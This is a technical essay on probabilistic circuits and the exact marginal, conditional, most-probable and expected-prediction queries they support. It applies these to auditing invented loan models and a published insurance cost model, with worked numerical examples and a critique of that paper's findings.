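# Auditing Models with Exact Queries on Probabilistic Circuits

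## Probabilistic circuits and the queries they answer exactly

A probabilistic circuit models a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. The circuit is a graph in which input nodes hold small distributions, usually over one variable each, product nodes multiply, and sum nodes take weighted averages. When the graph obeys certain rules about which variables each node combines, one pass through it gives the exact probability of any assignment of values to some of the variables, with the rest left open. As Choi and Darwiche (2017) recount in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, researchers first obtained such graphs in the early 2000s by converting other probabilistic models. From 2008 they also learned them directly from data, and in 2011 a variety with looser rules appeared, the sum-product network.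 Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, brought these and several related families under one name.

People who audit automated decisions have a practical reason to ask about cases that are only partly described. If a bank uses a model to score loan applications, a regulator or the bank's own risk team can run the model to get its output for one fully specified applicant. The more useful questions leave some details open, such as how likely approval is for an applicant from a given group, whatever their income, job and age, or for someone who has a steady income and left the question about their group blank.

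Questions like these reduce to two kinds of query. The answer to a marginal query is the probability of some variables' values, summed over all the others. The answer to a conditional query is the probability of some values given others, which is a ratio of two marginals. For example, the probability of approval given steady income is the probability of both together divided by the probability of steady income. Both kinds of query therefore require sums, and a term-by-term sum has about a billion terms for 30 unknown yes-or-no variables and about 10^30 for 100.

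Most models have no general shortcut for computing marginals. A Bayesian network describes a distribution by a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parent variables. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete assignment of values, which takes very little computation. Computing marginals on the same network is #P-complete, as Choi and colleagues point out. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve only deciding whether a solution exists. A polynomial-time method for any #P-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP. This is the worst case, and marginals remain easy to compute when the graph is close to a tree. But the running time of the exact methods grows exponentially with the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree.

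*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) gives the example of a neural classifier, which learns only one conditional distribution, that of the label given all the features. This distribution doesn't determine how likely one feature is given some others, so it can't supply the probabilities needed to average over a missing feature value. Neural generative models do represent whole joint distributions, and some compute the probability of a complete data point exactly. A language model does this for a text, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, computing the probability that a particular token appears in position 21, whatever the 20 tokens before it, requires a sum over 50,000^20 texts, about 10^94. The function being summed is a large non-linear network that no known algebra breaks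 into small pieces. Exact summation is therefore infeasible for large neural networks, and practitioners approximate.

Designers of probabilistic circuits start with models that make the sum tractable, then try to make those models as expressive as possible. Choi and colleagues call a model tractable for a kind of query if it can answer every such query exactly, in time at most polynomial in the size of the model. The size of a circuit is the number of edges in its graph. A model, including a circuit, can be tractable for one kind of query and intractable for another. For example, a Bayesian network is tractable for complete descriptions but not for marginals.

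### Inputs, products and sums

An input node holds a distribution simple enough to sum by hand or by formula, such as the probability that a yes-or-no variable is 1, or a bell curve over incomes. A product node multiplies the values of its children. A sum node multiplies each child's value by a non-negative weight and adds the results, and its weights normally add up to 1. The value at the root, or top node, is the probability of the description entered at the input nodes.

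The scope of a node is the set of variables that it depends on. An input node over income has the scope {income}, and a sum or product node has every variable that occurs anywhere below it. Two rules about scope do most of the work:

- A circuit is decomposable if every product node multiplies parts that share no variables.
- A circuit is smooth if every sum node adds up parts that cover the same variables.

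A decomposable product node treats its parts as independent. A smooth sum node represents a mixture, such as a population made up of two kinds of people in known proportions.

Products alone would make a poor model because they would treat all variables as independent. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that has to name a capital of South Africa and assigns equal probability to Cape Town and Pretoria. If it predicts all the letters at once and independently, it can output "Cretoria", because choosing C for the first letter has no effect on the others. A sum node fixes this by mixing two components, one that spells Cape Town and one that spells Pretoria. The letters are independent within each component but strongly dependent in the mixture. Stacking sums and products in layers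 gives mixtures of mixtures, so a modest graph can represent an exponentially large number of components.

### A loan circuit worked by hand

Here is an invented example with three yes-or-no variables. G is the applicant's group, I is whether the applicant has steady income, and D is the decision, with D=1 for approval. The root is a sum node with two children, Part A and Part B. Each part is a product node over three input nodes, one per variable.

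| | Weight at the root | P(G=1) | P(I=1) | P(D=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Part B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Part A could represent applicants who mostly have a steady income and mostly get the loan, and Part B applicants who mostly have neither. Nobody needs to have labelled applicants this way, because the parts only have to reproduce the pattern in the data. Both products multiply factors with separate variables, so the circuit is decomposable. Both children of the root cover G, I and D, so it is also smooth.

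A complete description is the easy case. For an approved applicant from group 1 with a steady income, every input node returns the probability of the observed value:

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.1296 + 0.0168 = 0.1464

Now the auditor asks for the overall approval rate, P(D=1), with G and I unknown. By definition this is a sum over the four combinations of G and I. Write A(G) for the input node of Part A over G, and so on:

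P(D=1) = sum over G and I of [0.6 × A(G) × A(I) × A(D=1) + 0.4 × B(G) × B(I) × B(D=1)]

Adding up a weighted average gives the same result as averaging the added-up parts, so the sum moves past the root and into each part. Inside Part A, G occurs in one factor only, and so does I. The sum over G therefore concerns A(G) alone and the sum over I concerns A(I) alone:

P(D=1) = 0.6 × [sum of A(G)] × [sum of A(I)] × 0.9 + 0.4 × [sum of B(G)] × [sum of B(I)] × 0.2

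Each bracket adds up a complete distribution, 0.3 + 0.7 or 0.8 + 0.2, and equals 1. What remains is

P(D=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The whole algorithm is in that last step. To leave a variable out, set its input nodes to 1 and evaluate the circuit as usual. The sum over four cases has disappeared, and with 100 unknown variables the sum over 10^30 cases would disappear in the same way. (For a number such as income, an input node can also return the probability of a range, so "income under 30,000" costs no more than "income unknown".)

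Conditionals need two such passes. For approval given group 1, the auditor sets the I inputs to 1 in both passes, and the D inputs to 1 in the second:

- P(D=1, G=1) = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.162 + 0.056 = 0.218
- P(G=1) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46
- P(D=1 | G=1) = 0.218 / 0.46 = 0.474

The same steps for group 0 give 0.402 / 0.54 = 0.744, so this invented bank's approval rate is 27 percentage points higher for group 0. For an applicant with a steady income and no stated group, the auditor sets the G inputs to 1 and finds P(D=1 | I=1) = 0.456 / 0.60 = 0.76.

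A second way to compute the conditionals shows where the gap comes from. Peharz proves that the conditional of a mixture is a mixture of the conditionals with new weights. Each part's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the evidence under that part, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Given G=1, Part A's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.391 and Part B's rises to 0.609. The approval rate is then 0.391 × 0.9 + 0.609 × 0.2, again 0.474. Given G=0, Part A's weight rises to 0.778. Within each part, the decision does not depend on the group, but the group is evidence about which part an applicant belongs to, and the parts have very different approval rates. The reweighted graph is itself a circuit, so an auditor with many questions about group 1 can condition once and reuse the result.

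Each of the three variables can be 0, 1 or unknown, which makes 27 partial descriptions, and this small graph gives the probability of each. With 50 variables there would be 3^50 descriptions, more than 10^23. Choi and Darwiche describe circuits as storing the results of exponentially many marginal queries, each of which a simple traversal can retrieve. A two-part circuit over 50 yes-or-no variables needs 101 numbers, while a full table of the distribution would need about 10^15.

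### What breaks when a rule fails

The derivation used decomposability when it pushed the sum over G into a single factor. Choi and Darwiche have a small counterexample that shows what happens otherwise. Take two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, and multiply a first factor, worth 1 if X=1 and 2 if X=0, by a second factor that depends on both variables:

| | First factor | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
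| X=1, Y=1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The weights do not add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the argument. The product gives the correct weight for each complete description, and these weights should add up to 3 + 4 + 10 + 12 = 29. Setting all the inputs to 1 instead gives (1 + 2) × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 54. The extra 25 comes from combinations where the two factors use different values of X. This happens because both factors depend on X, and when its inputs are all 1, nothing forces them to use the same value. This error cannot occur in a product whose factors share no variables.

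Violations of smoothness are harder to notice. Choi and Darwiche consider a sum of two terms: one equals 1 when X=1 and Y=1, and the other equals 1 when X=0, with no mention of Y. The sum is again correct for every complete description. But the total weight of X=0 should be 2, since Y can take either value, and the pass returns 1. Multiplying the second term by "Y=1 or Y=0" fixes this, because that factor is worth 1 for a complete description and 2 when Y is open. Any circuit over discrete variables can be made smooth this way with at most a polynomial increase in size, and Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property". Decomposability is much harder to add afterwards, since an efficient general method for doing so would make hard counting problems easy.

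Choi and colleagues prove that smoothness and decomposability are sufficient for a graph to return correct marginals in one pass, and necessary if it must do so for every choice of parameters. The proof expands the circuit into a sum of products. If a variable occurs twice in a product, the pass multiplies two separate sums where the right answer is a single sum of products, and for some parameters these differ. If a term lacks a variable, its result is too small by a factor equal to the number of values the variable can take. A circuit that breaks the rules may still give correct answers for particular parameters or with a cleverer algorithm. The three authors describe their manuscript as unfinished on their own page, but it is not the only source for the theorem. Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021) restate the result and build on it in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations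 for Probabilistic Inference*.

### Determinism and the most probable completion

Sometimes an auditor wants an example instead of a probability, such as a typical refused applicant. The most probable completion query fixes the known values, here D=0, and finds the most likely combination of values for all the other variables.

Replacing every sum in the same pass with a maximum does not always find the most probable case or its correct probability. On the loan circuit with nothing fixed, Part A's best case is G=0, I=1, D=1 with 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.3024, and Part B's best case reaches only 0.1568, so the pass returns 0.3024. This is the right case, but its true probability is 0.3096 because Part B also gives it 0.0072. The pass can also pick the wrong case. Suppose a sum node has three children with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first child puts all its probability on value a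 and the other two put all of theirs on value b. The maximum picks a with 0.4, although b has 0.6.

Determinism rules this out. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero, which makes the sum equal to the maximum. The upward pass then finds the right probability, and a downward pass collects the values by following the child that gave the maximum at each sum node. A split on an observed variable has this property automatically. For example, if one part of the loan circuit covered approved applicants and the other covered refused applicants, no complete description could belong to both.

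Choi and Darwiche show that finding the most probable completion is NP-complete for circuits that are only smooth and decomposable. They also note that early work on sum-product networks replaced sums with maximums in circuits without determinism, where this method is not correct, and that later papers caught the mistake. An auditor who gets a "most likely profile" from a circuit tool should therefore check that the circuit is deterministic.

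For some functions with a small decomposable circuit, every circuit that is also deterministic is exponentially larger. Summing out a variable generally destroys determinism, so finding the most likely values of a few variables, with the others summed out, remains hard even on a deterministic circuit. That query needs a stricter condition, marginal determinism, which requires the children of a sum node to differ in the variables the auditor is asking about.

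### Shared vtrees and the product of two circuits

Some questions involve two functions. For example, one circuit may describe the applicants and another a rule about them, and the auditor wants the probability that the rule holds. Multiplying the two functions and summing the product over all possible inputs gives the answer, provided that the product is also a smooth and decomposable circuit.

For this, the two circuits must divide up the variables in the same way. A vtree records such a division. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a binary tree with one variable at each leaf, so that every branching point splits the variables below it into a left and a right set. For the loan example, one vtree first separates G from {I, D} and then I from D. A circuit is structured decomposable if all its product nodes split their variables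 according to one such tree. If two circuits follow the same vtree, a simple recursion multiplies them. Two product nodes with the same variables split them identically, so the recursion multiplies the left parts together and the right parts together. For two sum nodes, it pairs every child of one with every child of the other and multiplies their weights.

Suppose the bank claims that applicants get loans exactly when they have a steady income. As a circuit, the rule is a sum of two products, "I=1 and D=1" and "I=0 and D=0". Multiplying it with the two parts of the loan circuit gives four terms, and after G drops out they are:

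- Part A, income and approval: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432
- Part A, no income and refusal: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012
- Part B, income and approval: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024
- Part B, no income and refusal: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224

They add up to 0.692, so the claim is true of about 69% of applicants. The same kind of multiplication also gives expected predictions (a predictor's average output over unobserved features) and moments such as the variance of that output.

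The product has at most as many edges as the two circuits' edge counts multiplied together. For two circuits of 10,000 edges each, that bound is 100 million, though Vergari and colleagues found that products in practice are much smaller. Without a matching split, multiplication is #P-hard, and they prove this even for two circuits that are both deterministic and structured decomposable, each with its own vtree. The loan circuit multiplies with every smooth and decomposable circuit because its parts are plain products over single variables, which can be bracketed to fit any vtree. For pairs whose splits don't match, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that rebuilds a circuit to follow a different vtree. The rebuilt circuit can be very large in general, but its size stays polynomial or nearly so for a class of circuits in which each node covers a contiguous stretch of the variables.

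| Property | What it makes tractable | Cost | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and decomposable | Marginals and conditionals | One pass for a marginal, two for a conditional | One pass can return wrong totals |
| Deterministic as well | Most probable completion | One pass up, one pass down | NP-complete |
| Smooth and decomposable, with a vtree shared by two circuits | Multiplying the two circuits | At most proportional to the product of their sizes | #P-hard in general |

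Each line of the table restricts which circuits can be used, and this can mean a larger graph for the same distribution. Whoever builds the circuit for the audit has to decide beforehand which queries will matter.

### Learning a circuit and compiling one

A circuit can be learned from data. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) describes the best-known method, a 2013 algorithm called LearnSPN. It starts with a table whose rows are people and whose columns are variables. First it clusters similar rows, and each cluster becomes a child of a sum node, weighted by its share of the rows. Within each cluster it tests the columns for statistical independence, and sets of columns that pass become the children of a product node. It repeats both steps until only single columns remain. Given 10,000 past loan applications, it might find 6,000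 similar ones, of which 30% are from group 1, 80% show steady income and 90% were approved. These figures would give Part A its weight of 0.6 and its three inputs. The resulting circuit is smooth and decomposable because clustering rows leaves the columns unchanged and splitting columns never puts one column in two places.

Other methods choose a large structure in advance, sometimes at random, and learn only its parameters. They use gradient descent, as neural networks do, or expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating which part of a mixture each row belongs to and re-estimating the parts. For deterministic circuits, a closed-form formula gives the best weights directly from the data, without iteration.

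A neural network can also produce a circuit's parameters. Grivas and colleagues had a language model read a text and output the weights and input distributions of a small circuit over up to the next 16 bytes. They used the circuit to draft text that the original model then checked, which made generation 5.15 times faster for one byte-level model and 2.24 times faster for another. This shows that circuits can work inside large current systems. However, only the circuit over the next few bytes can be queried exactly, and the network that produces its parameters remains as opaque as before.

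Circuits give up some expressiveness, and experts differ on how much. Peharz, a long-standing contributor to the field, holds that tractable models often compete well with intractable ones and sometimes beat them. Sidheekh and Natarajan find that circuits still struggle to capture dependencies as data become more complex and high-dimensional. In theory, a large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but some distributions with a compact Bayesian network require an exponentially large tractable circuit. Even a pass that is linear in the circuit's size is impractical when the circuit does not fit in memory.

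The other way to get a circuit is to convert an existing model into one, which is usually called knowledge compilation. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Mauá and colleagues, 2024) reports that this is a main method of inference for models from Bayesian networks to probabilistic programs. Tree-shaped Bayesian networks compile efficiently. Logical formulas can be compiled with off-the-shelf compilers that rely on SAT solvers, which search for an assignment that makes a formula true. According to *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023), these compilers work essentially by case analysis. The compiler picks a variable, treats "true" and "false" as two branches of a sum, and continues inside each branch. The result is deterministic because no case can fall into both branches.

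Computing marginals remains #P-hard, but compiling moves the work earlier. For some networks, the compiler takes impractically long or produces an impractically large circuit. For the others, the owner compiles once and can then run as many queries as necessary. Choi and Darwiche use this to explain an apparent contradiction. On Bayesian networks, finding the most probable completion is, in complexity terms, no harder than computing marginals, yet on smooth and decomposable circuits marginals are easy and the completion is hard. The work done in compiling would have been enough to find a completion as well, but the finished circuit does not contain the result.

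### What "exact" means

An exact answer is exact for the distribution that the circuit represents. Peharz adds one technical caveat, the rounding errors of finite-precision arithmetic. These are usually harmless, but a product of 1,000 probabilities of 0.1 is 10^-1000, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Implementations avoid this problem by working with logarithms.

How the circuit was made matters far more for an auditor. A circuit compiled from the bank's own model represents the same distribution as that model, so the result of an exact query is a fact about the model. A circuit learned from the bank's records is an estimate, so the 0.474 for group 1 includes any errors in that estimate, even though the arithmetic is exact. Peharz describes the problem with a model that strays too far from reality as "garbage in, garbage out". The figure also depends on the mix of applicants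 built into the circuit, and a different population would have a different approval rate.

### Compared with sampling

The usual alternative is to draw random cases from a model and count. Sampling has a great advantage, which is that it works with any model that can generate cases, including the large neural networks for which no exact sum is feasible. Its error is also easy to calculate. If an event has probability p and the auditor draws n independent samples, the standard error of the estimated frequency, relative to p itself, is

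√((1 − p) / (n × p))

For the loan circuit's approval rate of 0.62, a relative error of 1% takes only about 6,100 samples. Rare events take far more. If p is one in a million and the auditor accepts a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million samples. That many draws will contain the event about 100 times, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. With only a million draws, there is a 37% chance of never seeing the event. Sampling schemes that steer the draws towards the rare event can do much better, but the auditor needs a good idea beforehand of where to look.

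Sampling is also inefficient for conditional queries about rare cases. If a partial description fits one applicant in 10,000, a sampler that draws whole applicants discards, on average, 9,999 of every 10,000. To estimate an approval rate near one half within 10%, it needs 100 matching applicants, and so about a million draws, for each description. A circuit takes two passes for each description, however rare, and a pass through a graph with a million edges takes on the order of a million additions and multiplications.

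There is a separate reason to doubt a very small probability from a learned circuit, though. If the training data had 100,000 records, an event with probability one in a million probably never occurred in them. The circuit still gives a precise figure, but that figure depends on how its sums and products extrapolate from common cases. A hundred million samples from the same circuit would only confirm it.

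## Expected costs from an insurance model when some answers are missing

In the loan circuit, the bank's decision was one of the variables. More often, the audited model is a separate predictor, such as a formula that predicts a customer's yearly cost from a full description of the customer. If the customer has left some questions blank, the formula can't be evaluated directly. An auditor can still ask for its average output over all the answers the customer might have given, weighted by how likely each one is given the answers on the form. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) calls this average the expected prediction.

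Write f for the predictor and p for the distribution of people. The k-th moment of f is

M_k(f, p) = the average of f(x)^k over people x drawn from p

The first moment, M_1, is the mean, and the variance is M_2 minus the square of M_1. The expected prediction for a customer with missing answers is M_1 computed with p conditioned on the known answers. If the only known answer is "smoker", this is the predictor's mean output for smokers, so the same calculation can be used to compare groups.

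Computing this average is intractable for most pairs of f and p. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) shows that every moment can be computed exactly in polynomial time for one pair of model types, a circuit that models the population and a second circuit that serves as the predictor.

### What filling in the blanks gets wrong

The usual way to handle a blank is imputation, which means putting in a plausible value and running the predictor once. Suppose the bank from the loan example sets credit limits, in thousands of dollars, by the formula

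f = 10 + 5I − 2G

A steady income adds 5 and membership of group 1 takes off 2. Now two applicants state their group and leave the income question blank. From the loan circuit, P(I=1 | G=1) = 0.228 / 0.46 = 0.496 and P(I=1 | G=0) = 0.372 / 0.54 = 0.689. The formula is linear, so these probabilities can go straight into it. Two common kinds of imputation give quite different limits:

| Treatment of the missing income | Limit, G=1 | Limit, G=0 | Gap |
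|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected prediction | 10.48 | 13.44 | 2.97 |
| Average income (I = 0.6 for everyone) | 11.00 | 13.00 | 2.00 |
| Most probable income (I = 0 for group 1, I = 1 for group 0) | 8.00 | 15.00 | 7.00 |

The exact gap is 2.97 before the two means are rounded. Filling in the average income of the whole population leaves out that steady income is rarer in group 1. Filling in the most probable value reflects the group but exaggerates its effect, because a 50.4% chance of no steady income becomes a certainty. An auditor who used the wrong row would either understate the gap by a third or report more than twice the true gap.

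According to *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, replacing a missing answer with its average is a safe way to compute the expected cost only if the predictor is linear and the features are independent of one another. Income and group are not independent here.

### The recursion over pairs of nodes

Khosravi and colleagues use a regression circuit as the predictor. Its graph looks like that of a population circuit, but its nodes work differently. Each child of an OR node has a condition and a number attached. The circuit is deterministic, so at most one condition holds for any person, and the node returns that child's number plus the output of the graph below it. An AND node adds the outputs of its two parts, which concern different variables. For the loan formula, the root is an OR node with a single child carrying the number 10. Below it, an AND node joins an OR node over G (−2 if G=1, 0 if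 G=0) to an OR node over I (5 if I=1, 0 if I=0).

The algorithm for the mean, EC2, walks down both graphs together and visits pairs of nodes, one from each circuit. It uses two quantities for each pair. PR is the probability, under the population node, that the predictor node's condition holds, which comes from the same kind of circuit multiplication that gave 0.692 for the bank's claim about steady income. EC2 is the average of the predictor node's output, counted as zero wherever the condition fails. The rules are:

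- For a sum node and an OR node, pair every child i of the first with every child j of the second. Add up (weight of i) × [EC2(i, j) + (number on j) × PR(i, j)].
- For a product node and an AND node, return PR(left) × EC2(right) + PR(right) × EC2(left).
- At the bottom of both graphs, only the attached numbers and a check for agreement remain.

To condition on G=1, the auditor sets the probability of G=0 to zero in the population circuit and leaves the rest alone. The two parts of the loan circuit then give:

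| Step | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| PR over G | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| EC2 over G | 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 | 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 |
| EC2 over I (PR is 1) | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| AND node | 0.3 × 4 + 1 × (−0.6) = 0.6 | 0.7 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1.4) = −0.35 |
| Add 10 × PR | 0.6 + 3 = 3.6 | −0.35 + 7 = 6.65 |

The root returns 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 6.65 = 4.82. Dividing by P(G=1) = 0.46 gives 10.48, as before.

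MC2 computes higher moments with the same walk, but it keeps the averages of all powers up to k at each pair of nodes and combines them with the binomial formula. At an AND node, the average of (left + right)² is the average of left², plus twice the product of the two averages, plus the average of right². The middle term splits this way because the two sides are independent within a product node. For group 1, the second moment is 53.38 / 0.46 = 116.04. Subtracting the squared mean, 109.79, leaves a variance of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. This fits the limits in group 1, which are 13 or 8 with almost equal probability. Imputation gives a single limit, so it doesn't show this spread.

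The algorithm runs in O(k² × s × t) time, where s and t are the numbers of edges in the two circuits. The bound for the variance (k = 2) is therefore four times the bound for the mean (k = 1). Khosravi and colleagues call these bounds loose because the algorithm only compares nodes at the same place in the vtree. The program has to store the result for each pair of nodes to avoid recomputing it.

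The AND rule pairs left children with left children and right with right, so the two circuits must share a vtree. The OR rule requires the insurance model's circuit to be deterministic, meaning that only one child of an OR node is active for any input. The cross terms between children are then zero, so the k-th power of their sum equals the sum of their k-th powers. The population circuit doesn't need to be deterministic.

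### Where exact computation stops

Khosravi and colleagues prove that without a shared vtree, computing any moment is #P-hard, even for a regression circuit. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses and gives each occurrence of a variable its own copy. One small circuit represents a distribution in which all copies of a variable agree and every such assignment is equally likely, and it has to group the copies by variable to stay small. A small regression circuit groups the copies by clause and returns 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the regression circuit under that distribution is the share of assignments that satisfy the original formula, so computing it would make it possible to count the formula's solutions.

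Khosravi and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's output is NP-hard even with a shared vtree. A classifier of this kind passes its score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The problem is hard even for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum, when the population is a naive Bayes model, in which the features are independent once the class is known. Each of these models takes linear time to evaluate on its own. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* proves the hardness by multiplying the weighted sum by a very large constant. The sigmoid then becomes a switch between 0 and 1, and its average is the probability of a positive decision, which was already known to be hard to compute.

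The exact moments of the score are still available, and Khosravi and colleagues use them in a Taylor approximation:

expected output ≈ sum over k from 0 to d of [k-th derivative of the sigmoid at α / k!] × [k-th moment of (score − α)]

They take α close to the mean score and use only the terms up to k = 1 in their experiments. If α is exactly the mean, the k = 1 term is zero and the approximation is just the sigmoid of the mean score, which can be well off. Suppose the score is 1 or 5 with equal probability. The sigmoid of the mean score, 3, is 0.953, but the true average of the sigmoid is 0.862, because the sigmoid flattens out at high scores. Adding the k = 2 term, which uses the variance, gives 0.871. More terms don't always help, because the series for the sigmoid converges only for scores within a limited distance of α.

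*What to Expect of Classifiers?* takes a different approach for logistic regression. Infinitely many naive Bayes models give the same class probability as the classifier for every complete description, and the paper's algorithm picks the one that best fits the recorded features. The expected prediction is then the probability of the class given the known answers, which is a conditional query. The choice of model can greatly change the expected prediction. In the paper's two-feature example, two naive Bayes models agree with the same classifier on every complete description, but when nothing is known about a person, one gives a 50% chance of the positive class and the other gives 36%.

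The method did better than simple imputation in most tests. On a DNA data set with 60% of the features deleted, it reached a weighted F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy for unbalanced classes) of 76.6, against 66.2 for mean imputation. On census data with 80% deleted, it scored 73.5, while filling every gap with the feature's minimum scored 76.0. The method also limits the auditor to populations that a naive Bayes model can describe.

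### Tests with deleted features

Khosravi and colleagues tested the circuit method on four regression problems: predicting the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements, two control settings of an F16 aircraft, and yearly health insurance costs. For each, they drew a random balanced vtree and learned both circuits on it. They then deleted growing shares of the test features and compared the method's prediction error with that of imputation by the mean, the median, the most probable completion under the population circuit, and MICE, which repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others. EC2 had the lowest error overall. The most probable completion also did well, which they attributed to the quality of the learned population circuit.

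The Taylor version classified incomplete images more accurately than the imputation methods on two sets of 784-pixel images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The digit circuit classified complete images with 99.4% accuracy.

The running times, in seconds for one experimental setting on a laptop, were:

| Data set | Training records | Learning the population circuit (once) | EC2 | MICE | Sampling |
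|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 2,923 | 82 | 20 | 43 | 117 |
| F16 ailerons | 4,990 | 53 | 24 | 27 | 126 |
| Insurance | 936 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| F16 elevators | 11,619 | 2,105 | 31 | 364 | 994 |

The sampling column is for the method that draws people from the population circuit and runs the predictor on each. On the small insurance data, exact computation saved no time over MICE. On the elevator data it saved 333 seconds per setting, so after seven settings the time saved exceeds the 35 minutes spent on learning.

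### The insurance audit

Khosravi and colleagues then imagined that an insurer had hired them to examine its cost model, and queried the two circuits they had learned from the insurance data. The model's average predicted yearly costs, in dollars, were:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 31,355 | |
| Non-smokers | 8,741 | |
| Women | 14,170 | |
| Men | 13,196 | |
| Women who smoke and have one child, southeast | 30,974 | 11,229 |
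| Women who smoke and have one child, southwest | 27,250 | 7,717 |

The gap between smokers and non-smokers is 22,614 and the gap between women and men is 974. Khosravi and colleagues found this reassuring and wrote that the opposite pattern would have suggested an unfair or faulty model. They read the standard deviations for the two regional groups as a sign that the model treats these women quite differently in the two regions.

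The gender query was meant to test whether the model is biased by gender, but a gap between group means can't settle that. In the loan formula, the term −2G accounts for 2.00 of the 2.97 gap, and the other 0.97 arises because fewer people in group 1 have a steady income. If the bank deleted −2G, the formula would no longer depend on group but would still produce a gap of 0.97. If the bank instead replaced −2G with +0.97G, the gap would vanish, but two applicants with the same income from different groups would get different limits. To see whether a predictor uses gender, an auditor has to compare its outputs for descriptions that differ only in gender. Determining whether gender or smoking causes the costs requires causal assumptions that neither circuit contains.

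More basically, the gender figure reverses the difference in the records. The circuits give women costs $974 higher than men's, but an online analysis of the full file, *U.S. Medical Insurance Costs*, gives average charges of $12,569.58 for women and $13,956.75 for men, which is $1,387 higher for men. Khosravi and colleagues also call the data real-world, but according to RDocumentation's *insurance*, the 1,338 records are a simulation based on demographic statistics from the US Census Bureau. The R Project help page for the data links to the same Kaggle file that they used.

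Some difference is expected, since the circuits learned from only 936 of the records. But choosing 936 records at random would typically move the gap by about 430 dollars, and the two figures are 2,361 dollars apart. The most likely explanation is an error in one of the two learned circuits, so an auditor who has the records should check the circuits against simple averages like these before using them for harder queries.

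No such check is possible for the regional groups, because only 4 and 3 records match the two descriptions. Khosravi and colleagues give this as a reason to use circuits. Another reason is that two insurers could compare their models without sharing their customers' data. But if an auditor had only those seven records, and costs varied as much as the table's two standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the means would be about 7,200 dollars, nearly twice the gap of 3,724 dollars.

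Besides the seven records, the circuits learn patterns from other smokers, other women and other people in the southeast, and combine them according to the circuits' structure. This can make the estimate much better than the raw one if the patterns carry over to women who smoke and have one child, but the query doesn't test whether they do. The standard deviations don't help with this either, because they measure how much predicted costs differ between people in the group, not how uncertain the mean is. An auditor could get some idea of that uncertainty by relearning both circuits on resampled records, say 50 times, and checking how much the regional gap changes. Until someone has done that, I would treat the 3,724 as a reason to collect more records, not as a finding about the insurer.

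### Decision trees

Many of the predictors that insurers and banks use are decision trees or sums of many trees, and for these the calculation is much easier. A tree asks a series of questions about single features and ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, show that its expected prediction is

sum over leaves of [leaf value × P(the person reaches the leaf and has the known answers)] / P(the known answers)

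Each probability in this formula is a marginal query, because the path to a leaf fixes only the values or ranges of a few features. Any smooth and decomposable circuit can answer it without a shared vtree or a second circuit. The loan formula, written as a tree, has two leaves for group 1, with values 13 (steady income) and 8 (no steady income). Their probabilities under the circuit are 0.228 and 0.232, and (13 × 0.228 + 8 × 0.232) / 0.46 is again 10.48. The same formula with squared leaf values gives the second moment, because each person reaches exactly one leaf.

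For a forest, the mean is the weighted sum of the trees' means. A hundred trees of depth 5 have at most 3,200 leaves, so the calculation takes at most 3,200 passes through the circuit, plus one for the known answers. The second moment of a forest needs a probability for every pair of leaves from different trees, which still takes polynomial time. The calculation is also exact for classification trees whose leaves hold class probabilities. For a boosted classifier that adds up its trees and applies a sigmoid to the total, the sigmoid again prevents an exact calculation.

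Standard software handles missing features more crudely. XGBoost, a popular program for learning sums of trees, sends a person with a missing feature down a default branch, which it learns from training examples with missing values. C4.5, an older algorithm, follows all the branches and weights them by their shares of the training data, which amounts to assuming that the features depend on each other only as the tree's structure allows. *Mind the Missing Split* (2026) applies a similar idea to random forests, but takes the branch weights from separate models that estimate the missing feature.

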